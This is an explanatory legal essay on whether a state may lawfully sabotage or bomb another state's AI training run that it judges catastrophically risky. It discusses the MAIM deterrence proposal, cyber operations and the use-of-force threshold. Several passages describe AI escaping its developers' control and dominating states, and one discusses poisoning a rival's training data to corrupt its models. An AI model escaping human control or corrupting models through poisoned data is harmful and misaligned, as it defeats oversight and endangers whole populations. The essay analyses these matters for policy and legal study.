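# Self-Defense Law and the Sabotage of a Foreign AI Project Judged Reckless

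## What is the dispute, and which rules of law govern it?

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with a few exceptions, the most important of which is self-defense. The governments that wrote these rules into the Charter of the United Nations in 1945 had invading armies in mind. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise an unfamiliar case under these rules. One state concludes that another's AI project may cause a catastrophe far beyond that country's borders, and considers sabotaging or bombing the project. The other government sincerely disagrees about the danger.

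Suppose State B has finished a large data center and will start a training run there in 30 days. A training run is the long computation that produces a working AI model, and this one will take 180 days. On the advice of its scientists, State A estimates a 10 percent chance that the run will lead to a worldwide loss-of-control disaster. State B estimates the chance at 0.1 percent and denies that its project is reckless. State A could disable the data center with a cyber operation or destroy it with a missile.

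Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat this as the one new danger in a race between states to build advanced AI. The other dangers they describe, being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, are familiar from earlier arms races. They focus on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might copy itself in great numbers, and if it escaped human control, it could dominate states instead of serving one of them, and State B's own population would be among the victims.

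A state's danger threshold is the level of risk at which it considers an AI project too dangerous to continue. Two states can disagree about a project because they estimate its risk differently or because they tolerate different amounts of risk. In the example, they disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Even if both governments would stop any project with a 1 percent chance of worldwide disaster, State A would still want this one stopped and State B would still go ahead.

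State A's estimate of the risk is one hundred times State B's. If the disaster would kill one person in a hundred worldwide, or about 80 million people, the expected toll of the training run is 8 million deaths by State A's estimate and 80,000 by State B's. Yet even by State A's estimate, there is a nine in ten chance that a missile would destroy a project that would not have caused the disaster.

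Better spying alone would probably not settle the disagreement between State A and State B. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way one counts planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise and often wrong. They conclude that different parties are likely to judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently. The chance of a disaster seems even harder to agree on, because it depends on how a model that nobody has trained yet will behave. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state may learn exactly what its rival is building and still fail to predict what the technology will do.

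### Sabotage as a proposed strategy

The states are invented, but strategists already discuss this kind of sabotage in print. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They described a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power strikes because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers already live under this regime. They present MAIM as a description,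 not as advocacy of attacks.

That self-description needs some qualification. Delaney finds in the original paper both a descriptive claim, that fear of sabotage will restrain states, and a normative one, that states should try to make this restraint stronger and more stable. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article for a general audience that MAIM's originators published in TIME, argues that the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing AI projects "will provoke retaliation". Urging a government to issue a threat is consistent with hoping that it never has to carry the threat out, but it is still advocacy. Because the UN Charter restricts threats as well as attacks, the warning also raises a legal question of its own.

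The word "sabotage" covers a great deal in this debate. Delaney ranks the possible actions by severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
- unattributed physical sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent

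He considers the milder actions much likelier than the severe ones, since states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. Overall, he estimates a chance of about 25 percent that such pressure will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities for a case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotaging: 70 percent that China expects a US lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that China then acts, and 60 percent that the United States backs down. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but he takes the scenario seriously.

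Delaney also discusses the danger threshold as a strategic problem. No single moment marks when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and a builder can enlarge its training runs so gradually that no step seems to call for a response. He answers that a vague line can still deter. Russia is cautious, for example, even though nobody has published exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down. A vague line may be enough for deterrence, but it is less helpful to a government that has to explain afterwards why the danger justified force on a particular day.

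MAIM is motivated mostly by the fear that a rival will succeed. Loss of control is a supporting reason, since a superintelligence that escaped its American developers could disempower both the United States and China, which Beijing would consider no better than American supremacy. In the example of States A and B, State A objects to the project because it expects State B to fail to control what it builds, and rivalry plays no part.

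Rivalry is also the main subject of *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it. He starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, exists or is about to. He then examines how AGI might shift power between the United States and China, and large-scale loss of control is one of the five mechanisms he considers. Several of his nine recommendations are undramatic, such as that Washington open diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as with allies, and that it find a technically sound way to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds.

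The recommendation closest to the present question is that the United States conduct a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine recommendations is to carry out a bombing, though Stokes discusses sabotage and strikes as options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes a passage saying that a state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and another in which Stokes judges that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning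 that the military option would be the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

The sharpest reply came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. It appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper whose report of 4 September 2026 brought the study wide attention. Hartung said that striking Chinese data centers because of how someone might or might not use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness", and he warned of a war between two nuclear powers. Evidently, a state that bombs an AI project can be accused of recklessness just as the state building it can. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Chinese-language news site, used Hartung's phrase in its headline and added that technological competition is no reason to declare war, though its writer conceded that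 a think tank's report is not a decision of the US government. The same commentary reports that Stokes said at an online event the day before that US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The intelligence needed depends on what the law accepts as a justification.

### The rules on force

Almost every state is a member of the United Nations and is bound by its Charter, which is a treaty. Article 2(4) forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Conduct that counts as a "use of force" is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. Firing a missile at State B's data center clearly counts, but whether a cyber operation does depends largely on what it does.

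Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks and so permit self-defense. Nicaragua had brought that case against the United States over its support for rebels and its mining of Nicaraguan harbors. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 permits a state to act before an attack has begun. The requirement of an armed attack is a difficulty for State A, because State B has attacked nobody and does not intend to.

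A state acting in self-defense must also report its measures immediately to the UN Security Council, which governments do by letter to the Council's president. The right to self-defense lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. In the Nicaragua case, the judges treated a failure to report as a sign that the state might not have believed it was acting in self-defense, though they did not make reporting a condition of lawful self-defense under customary law. The reporting duty is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage, which is much of what MAIM's theorists have in mind. If State A disables the data center with malware and hopes that nobody traces it, reporting the attack would reveal its responsibility, but staying silent would weaken the legal argument it may need later.

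Force is also lawful when the Security Council authorizes it. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The legal threshold is lower than for self-defense, because the Council can act on a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack, and it could in principle decide that a reckless AI project is such a threat. But State B could veto the resolution if it is a permanent member, or a friendly permanent member could veto it on State B's behalf. Both countries in the CNAS study have a veto. Whether the Council could judge AI dangers under rules that states agreed on beforehand is a separate question.

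A government may also invite foreign forces to act on its own territory, and force that stays within the terms of a valid invitation does not breach Article 2(4). State B is unlikely to invite a strike on a project it considers safe, so consent does not help State A while the two states disagree about whether an emergency is coming. State B might consent in an actual emergency, for example if its engineers had lost control of the system on day 100 of the training run and State A had the better means of shutting down the data center.

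Customary international law applies alongside the Charter. It consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. The ban on force and the right of self-defense exist in custom as well as in the Charter, but custom adds two limits on self-defense that Article 51 does not state. The use of force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful means would do, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force than stopping the attack requires. State A would have to meet both requirements even if it could show that it faced an armed attack. Because custom is based on practice, it can change, and what governments say about one strike may affect the rule that applies to the next.

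### Who decides whether a claim of self-defense is good

A court may never decide the dispute, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction through a special agreement, a treaty clause or a standing declaration. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a standing declaration in force, and it has reservations. The Court can also be slow. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the Court did not reject its claim of self-defense until 2003.

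An ICJ judgment binds only the parties to the case, and only in respect of that case. The Court's advisory opinions, which it gives at the request of UN bodies, are not themselves binding. The Security Council is responsible for enforcing judgments, and in 1986 the United States vetoed a Council resolution calling for US compliance with the Nicaragua judgment. The Court's definition of an armed attack therefore does not bind States A and B the way a supreme court's ruling binds lower courts, but it still carries great weight. Later judges usually follow the Court's earlier reasoning, and governments and scholars cite it as the best available evidence of customary law.

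In practice, other governments do most of the judging of self-defense claims. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows the usual sequence. Russia invoked Article 51 and reported to the Security Council on the day of the invasion. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution against itself. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then deplored the invasion as aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The vote did not bind Russia, but it left little doubt that most governments rejected its legal claim. Ukraine took Russia to the ICJ under a clause in the Genocide Convention, but in 2024 the judges found that this clause gave them no power to rule on whether the invasion itself was lawful.

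Verdicts of this kind are less reliable than a court's because governments condemn their rivals more readily than their allies. Many governments also say nothing, and their silence is hard to interpret. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may count as accepting it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Silence about a covert cyber operation that nobody has acknowledged would often not meet those conditions.

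State A would thus have to defend its 10 percent estimate before governments that had not seen its classified evidence, many of which would lack experts able to choose between its figure and State B's. If it failed to persuade them, State A would have used force unlawfully, and if its missile strike was grave enough to count as an armed attack, State B would have the right of self-defense.

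## Which acts and threats of sabotage count as a use of force?

State A needs a legal justification only for an act that would otherwise break a rule, and its options for stopping State B's training run differ greatly in which rules, if any, they would break. The ban on force is the strictest. The rule against intervention forbids coercing a state over matters it may decide freely. Sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, may also protect computers there from foreign intrusion, but governments disagree about how far. If State A could stop the project without breaking any of these rules, it would not have to defend its 10 percent estimate to anyone.

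| State A's action | Use of force? | Prohibited intervention? | Breach of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on the project or copying its files | No | No | Disputed |
| Corrupting the training data | Probably not | Depends on the aim | Disputed |
| Disabling computers remotely without damaging them | Disputed | Probably, if the aim is to stop the project | Yes, for most governments with a stated view |
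| Physically destroying equipment, by malware or by hand | Yes, though some lawyers exempt trivial damage | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing the data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When a cyber operation is force

The Charter does not define force. Its drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, according to *Use of force*, a page where CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, collects governments' legal positions. Lawyers were at first unsure whether the ban covered malware, because it is so unlike an invasion by an army. They started from an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice (1996) said that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed".

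The usual test for cyber operations comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law by an international group of experts that first appeared in 2013. Under this test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. Scale is the amount of harm, and effects are the kind of harm. The experts borrowed the phrase from the Nicaragua judgment, where the judges had used it to separate armed attacks from lesser force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that no state had objected to the borrowing and that a growing number had adopted the test. (Michael Schmitt directed the manual, and *jus ad bellum* is the Latin name for the law on resorting to force.)

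Governments agree most readily about physical harm. On the US view, a cyber operation is force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would do. American officials have given the examples of triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. The Tallinn experts use a lower threshold, quoted by SecurityWeek, under which any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is force. Malware that burned out State B's chips would meet that standard, as would a saboteur setting fire to the transformers. State A could not escape the ban by hiring local criminals, because a state is responsible for people who act on its instructions.

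An operation that stops machines without damaging them is harder to classify. Suppose State A erases everything on the data center's computers, and State B loses two months of work but no hardware. The national positions that CCDCOE collects differ on whether this kind of operation is a use of force. Israel ties force to expected physical damage, injury or death, though it leaves room to reconsider. Italy says it is controversial whether loss of function alone qualifies. Ireland would include a significant impairment of critical infrastructure, and Norway would include digital sabotage that severely disrupts power, telecommunications or banking. But as of 2022, no state that had suffered such a non-destructive operation had called it a use of force.

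For these cases, the Tallinn experts listed thirteen factors that governments would probably weigh, including how severe, immediate and invasive the operation is, whether it is military in character, and what it targets. Only severity can be decisive by itself. Schmitt and Pakkam caution that governments choose which factors to apply, so there is no agreed test. State A's operation would be immediate, invasive and run by a state. Its severity depends on who relies on the computers. Nobody yet depends on a half-trained model, but erasing the building's disks looks much more like force if they also hold hospital and bank records.

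### Stuxnet and the silence of governments

The best-known contested case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough for an armed attack. Stuxnet also counts as a use of force under the American test, since a bomb that wrecked the same centrifuges would plainly have counted.

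However, no government, including Iran's, has said so. Scholars were also slow to take up the question, as Foltz (2012) remarked in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. In 2021 Brazil observed that no state was known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force, and it treated this lack of precedent as a reason for caution in comparing cyber operations with bombs.

Iran's silence is weak evidence that it considered Stuxnet lawful. A victim may be unsure who attacked it, or may not want to reveal how much it lost. In 2020, Iran's armed forces declared that cyber operations count as force if they cause widespread and grave material damage, and stressed the protection of vital infrastructure, whether publicly or privately owned. A government that destroyed State B's chips with malware could hope for similar silence but could not rely on it. The US Defense Department's top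 lawyer warned in 2020 that even when an operation does not amount to force, the target state may disagree.

### Bombing, and the data centers hit in 2026

A missile strike is clearly a use of force, and militaries have already begun to attack data centers. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian state media said the facility in Bahrain supported US military and intelligence operations. Ten days later a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck an Iranian state bank's data center in Tehran,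 according to Georgia Tech. Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026) examines similar Russian and Ukrainian attacks.

The legal debate about these attacks mostly concerns targeting. In a war, a state may attack a data center that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. But States A and B are at peace, and State A may not start a war just because State B's data center would be a legitimate target during one. In an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, Paul Stephan distinguishes the law on how states may fight from the law on when they may fight. A strike by State A would have to satisfy both, because the International Court of Justice requires even proportionate self-defense to comply with the law of armed conflict.

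### Coercion and sovereignty

An act that falls short of force may still be a prohibited intervention. Under the Nicaragua judgment, the act must bear on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion. Whether to build advanced AI seems to be such a matter as long as no treaty limits State B's training runs. State A could object that a project endangering the whole world is no state's internal affair, but many domestic decisions have effects abroad. The objection would be much stronger if State A could point to an existing duty that State B was breaching.

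Coercion is the more disputed element. The Dutch government says in the Cyber Policy Portal that coercion means compelling a state against its will to act or not act, and that the aim must be to change the state's behavior. In CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, Estonia takes a similar position, while Australia and the Czech Republic focus on depriving a state of its ability to control its own affairs. The African Union says that a state can be coerced without losing all freedom of choice, and that a failed attempt is still unlawful.

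These definitions can give different answers for the same sabotage. Suppose State A secretly ruins State B's training run and State B blames a software fault. State B still wants the model and will try again, so State A has arguably not compelled it to change its behavior. Under the Australian definition, State A may well have coerced State B, because it has taken away State B's practical control over its own project. If State A lets State B know who did it and why, hoping State B will give up, the act is coercive under both definitions. Sabotage meant to deter, as under MAIM, is therefore harder to defend than sabotage meant to stay secret.

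Even spying could be unlawful as a violation of sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three camps on this question. France and the African Union treat any unauthorized access to computers on a state's territory as a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate sovereignty rule exists for cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position, which leaves both countries' intelligence agencies freer to operate abroad.

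Kurosaki argues that AI is increasing the disadvantages of this freedom. Copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaves the original working normally, so the theft is not a violation under the Western test. Corrupted training data is harder to classify, because it may be months or years before anyone can show that the model works badly. The United States now regards AI systems as assets to protect, but its reluctance to endorse a sovereignty rule leaves it without a clear basis for calling such intrusions unlawful. State A would face the same choice, since any rule it invoked to protect its own laboratories would also protect State B's.

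### Corn and Jensen on China's AI data

*"Attacking" Big Data*, by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen (2023), is the closest legal study of State A's problem. They ask whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to impede China's development of AI. They start from China's access to very large data sets, which they consider an advantage in training AI systems, and from a US commission's finding that small manipulations of data can change how such systems operate. Their main example is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to mislead the system that learns from it. They say they are not advocating such actions.

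According to an analysis summarized in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, an online series from West Point, the US military academy, data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, and most cyber operations, even ones that disrupt a system or deny access to it, also fall below the threshold. This is plausible under the scale-and-effects test, because a corrupted data set injures nobody and breaks no equipment. The United States would then not have to claim self-defense, so the question of how imminent an attack must be would not arise.

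Corn and Jensen also find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they compare it to espionage in this respect. They note that states have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. On their account, the United States let the Soviet Union obtain doctored software in the early 1980s that led to a major pipeline disaster. This history shows that sabotage is common but doesn't establish that it is lawful. A cyber operation that blew up a pipeline today would be a use of force under the US government's test.

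Their main reservation concerns coercion, which they judge by the outcome the saboteur intends rather than by the kind of data or the corruption itself. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be a prohibited intervention. The source of the data and its current value to AI development would also matter. They want each operation judged on its facts because there is hardly any state practice on coercive cyber interventions.

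They then ask whether China's own conduct would justify a forcible response, and conclude that its development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out self-defense. Research that makes a rival richer or militarily stronger is not yet violence against anyone. In most cases they do not consider it a prohibited intervention either, so it would not justify countermeasures on that ground. On their analysis, the United States may still obstruct the research by means that are lawful without either justification.

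Corn and Jensen wrote about slowing a competitor, whereas State A wants to end a project. By their test, this aim makes the sabotage look coercive, because State A would be trying to decide for State B that the model will not exist. Kurosaki doubts that covertly manipulating training data takes away a state's freedom to choose its policies. This doubt seems right when the manipulation leaves a hidden flaw in a model that State B then uses, but less convincing when it is meant to end the project.

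Staying below the threshold of force would also be difficult, and the methods that need the least justification can probably only delay State B. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a single disruption may set State B back only days or weeks. To stop the project for good, State A would have to either destroy the hardware, which is a use of force, or repeat its smaller operations for months. The law is unsettled on whether the effects of many small operations can be added together to reach the threshold, as Schmitt notes in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*. Poisoning could also make the loss of control that State A fears more likely, since a corrupted model may behave less predictably than a clean one.

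### Threatening sabotage

Since MAIM relies on deterrence, the law on threats matters to it as much as the law on force. The International Court of Justice said in its nuclear weapons opinion that if using force in a given case would be illegal, for whatever reason, then threatening to use it is illegal too. One of the Court's examples was a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A demand that State B abandon its AI project or lose its data center closely resembles that example.

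Nuclear deterrence, the model for MAIM, is easier to defend. The Court described it as an effort to discourage military aggression, and did not hold that possessing nuclear weapons is always an unlawful threat. Whether it is depends on whether the force the state would use is lawful, including whether it is necessary and proportionate. A government that promises to answer a nuclear attack is at least threatening to respond to an armed attack, whereas State A would be threatening to respond to a training run in another country. Unless the training run could justify self-defense, State A's threat to bomb would be unlawful even if it succeeded and was never carried out.

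Not every warning is a threat of force. Finland holds that a threatened cyberattack must be sufficiently precise and directed against another state to count as one, and Japan describes a threat of force as signaling that force will follow unless the other side accepts certain demands. The people who proposed MAIM are private citizens, so their articles cannot breach Article 2(4). A government that adopted their warning of retaliation might mean only sanctions. A threat of non-forcible sabotage would not breach the ban on force either, although the African Union considers that threats of intervention can themselves be coercive. But MAIM also includes bombing, and the more clearly a government spells out that part, the harder it is to deny that it is threatening force.

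Under this rule, warning a state of a strike is itself a breach if the strike would be unlawful, and the warning does not make the strike lawful. This is awkward because State B would surely prefer an ultimatum to a missile without notice, and an ultimatum at least leaves time to negotiate.

### What State B may do in reply

State B may always respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. If State A has broken an international obligation, State B may also be able to take countermeasures. But if State B has previously denied that network intrusions breach sovereignty, it will struggle to call State A's intrusion a breach.

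State B could reply with force only if it had suffered an armed attack. Bombing a large data center would very probably qualify, but merely disabling it probably would not. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a worked example about a power grid, the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling the operation an armed attack. Malware that destroys a limited amount of hardware falls between these cases, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. State B could therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return.

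The United States does not accept this gap. CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls it an outlier for holding that any illegal use of force gives rise to a right of self-defense, and Schmitt considers that view less supportable than the majority's. If State B were the United States, it might therefore respond to burned-out chips with military force that most other governments would consider unlawful. A state acting in self-defense need not respond in kind. Israel and Finland both say that a state may answer a sufficiently grave cyberattack with conventional weapons. Stephan, in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, proposes a norm against armed responses to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury to people or property. That norm would rule out a missile strike on State A if it had only corrupted State B's files.

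State B's force must also serve defense and not punishment. The International Court of Justice noted that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful". If State A destroyed the data center in one strike and plainly intended nothing further, State B would have no continuing attack to stop. State B would have to show that more strikes were coming, which would be easy if State A had announced that it would hit every new training run. State B could cite a deterrence policy like MAIM as that evidence.

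None of this gives State B a right to fight back if State A's strike was lawful self-defense. In 1949 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, trying senior officials of the German government, held that there can be no self-defense against self-defense. The right exists to stop unlawful force. If lawful defensive force also gave its target a right to respond, both sides could lawfully go on fighting. State B would therefore have to accept the loss of its data center, even if it sincerely believed the project was safe.

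The two governments will disagree about which situation they are in. State A will call its missile a defense against a catastrophe that State B was about to cause. State B will say that it was running computers on its own territory when a missile hit them. If State B fires back, State A will treat this as a new armed attack and claim a right to answer it. Each could cite Article 51 to the Security Council in good faith. At most one of them can be right about the first exchange, and both may have acted unlawfully, for example if State A had no right to strike and State B's reply far exceeded what was needed to prevent another strike. State B has the simpler case at the start, because everyone can see that a missile has landed, while State A has to explain how a training run that has harmed nobody could count as an attack.

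## Can building a dangerous AI system be an armed attack?

If State A bombs State B's data center, it will have to identify the attack it was responding to, and its answer will depend on what it fears. It might fear that State B will use the finished system as a weapon, use it to dominate other countries without fighting them, or lose control of it. Arguments for sabotage often combine these fears. For example, Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes MAIM's originators, who write that a rival's project threatens other states' survival if the rival loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control and the AI is powerful. Both possibilities give a strategist reason to watch the data center, but a lawyer has to distinguish between them because losing control of an AI is an accident, while using it against someone is deliberate.

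A government can also be reckless without wanting power over anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the United States and China might "recklessly rush" to superintelligence for economic reasons even if they credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. State A sees State B in roughly this way.

### Gravity, an author and perhaps an intention

A use of force must be grave to count as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from a "mere frontier incident". It held that a state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the raid would have counted as one had regular troops carried it out. Supplying weapons to rebels does not meet this standard. Arms had reached the opposition in El Salvador through Nicaragua, and the court held that this flow of arms would not have been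 an armed attack even at its peak and even if Nicaragua's government had taken part. If giving weapons to people who are already fighting is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how building a dangerous AI system at home could be one.

A state claiming self-defense must also show who attacked it. The United States justified its first strike on Iranian oil platforms by pointing to a missile that had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had. The International Court of Justice (2003) did not decide who fired it. The court placed the burden of proof on the United States, found its satellite images unclear and its main witness unreliable, and concluded that it had not shown an armed attack by Iran.

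Whether the attacker must also intend the harm is disputed. The main authority for requiring intent is a passage in the same judgment. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was behind every incident on the American list, but they still found no armed attack. The missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometers away, so whoever fired it could only have programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters, not that particular ship. Another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, had struck a mine, but the United States had not shown that anyone laid it "with the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

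On a broad reading, this means that there is no armed attack unless the attacker wanted to harm the particular victim. State A's claim would then fail immediately, because State B does not want to harm anyone. But the broad reading would also lead to the odd result that a government could scatter mines across a busy strait, without caring whose ships it sank, and not have committed an armed attack.

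A narrower reading fits the case better. Iran was at war with Iraq, ships from many countries were using the Gulf, and the United States claimed to be defending only itself. The judges therefore had to decide whether the United States was the target or a bystander in someone else's war. They also considered the combined gravity of the incidents. When they later discussed a mine that had damaged an American warship, they left open whether mining a single warship could be enough to trigger self-defense, and they did not mention specific intention.

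Even the narrower reading does not help State A much, because nobody in State B has used a weapon. In the Gulf, somebody had deliberately fired missiles and laid mines, and the judges were asking whom they were meant to hit.

### Buchan on force without intention

Russell Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that most specialists think a state breaches the wider ban in Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. The few who have examined intention closely generally require a hostile intention toward the particular state harmed. On their view, a state that fires a missile at one country and hits another by mistake does not breach the ban with respect to the country it hits. They treat an effect as intended if it was virtually certain to follow, but State A's own estimate of 10 percent is far below that threshold.

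Buchan rejects the intention requirement. Its defenders often cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened because the pilots had outdated maps. China protested but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force, and some scholars infer that an unintended strike does not break it. Buchan draws the opposite conclusion from the Security Council debate, in which China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. He also points out that no government has made intention or negligence a condition in recent statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

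This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Buchan concedes that China, Russia and Iraq did not mention the ban on force, and a government that leaves intention out of a statement on cyber operations has not necessarily rejected it.

Buchan would instead limit responsibility by causation, to harm that would not have happened without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. Suppose a storm brings down a state's surveillance drone in another country, injuring people there. Under this test, the state has used force if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the weather was freakishly bad.

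He applies the same test to an AI system that gains an ability to attack that its developers never gave it. In his view, states should not deploy AI systems unless they are reasonably confident about how the systems will behave, and a state that deploys one without this confidence should answer for any forcible effects. In one of his examples, which comes close to loss of control, a system meant only to defend a state's own networks malfunctions and attacks computers in another country.

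This approach would help State A more than an intention requirement would, but it doesn't settle how likely the harm has to be. Buchan's wording on this varies. In some places a reasonable state must have realized that the effects "would have occurred", and in others it need only have foreseen "the potential for force to be used". State B's estimate of 0.1 percent might meet the looser wording, while State A's estimate of 10 percent would fail the stricter one.

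Timing is a bigger obstacle. Buchan understands the ban on the use of force as covering harmful effects, so in his view merely sending troops into another country is not a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat. By the same reasoning, a training run that has harmed nobody is not a use of force, however reckless.

He is also writing about Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, and an accident that breaks that ban need not be an armed attack. A state that bombs another by mistake may owe reparation without the victim having a right to respond with force. It makes sense to hold governments liable for mistakes without treating every serious one as grounds for war.

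That argument is much weaker while the harm continues. Suppose an automated coastal battery in State B malfunctions and begins shelling a port in State A, and nobody in State B can switch it off. It would be strange if State B's lack of hostile intent barred State A from destroying the battery. An intention requirement that covered this case would make State A's right to protect its port depend on what officials in State B were thinking.

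### The fear that State B will use its AI as a weapon

If State B used its AI to crash State A's power grid and people died as a result, all the elements of an armed attack could be present. The harm would be grave, and State B would have caused it deliberately.

Having the means to attack is not the same as attacking. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and took it as proof of aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice called this argument irrelevant, because the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If a government may buy tanks that have no civilian use, it may presumably also train a model that could design medicines as well as cyberattacks.

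State A would have a stronger case if it had evidence that State B had decided to attack and was preparing to do it. The argument would then be about how close the attack was, which is the subject of the dispute over anticipatory self-defense. In the example, State A has no such evidence and does not even suspect State B of planning an attack.

### Is a bid for superintelligence aggression?

Supporters of MAIM think that a state can threaten others gravely enough to justify sabotage before it decides to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, make the fullest case for this view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly invent weapons its rivals could not match, and might even make their nuclear deterrents useless. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the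 technology peacefully. They think a state could gain this lead quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help.

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that pursuing this kind of dominance "can be considered an act of war". They are answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". They reply that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that the saboteur is only trying to preserve some balance of power.

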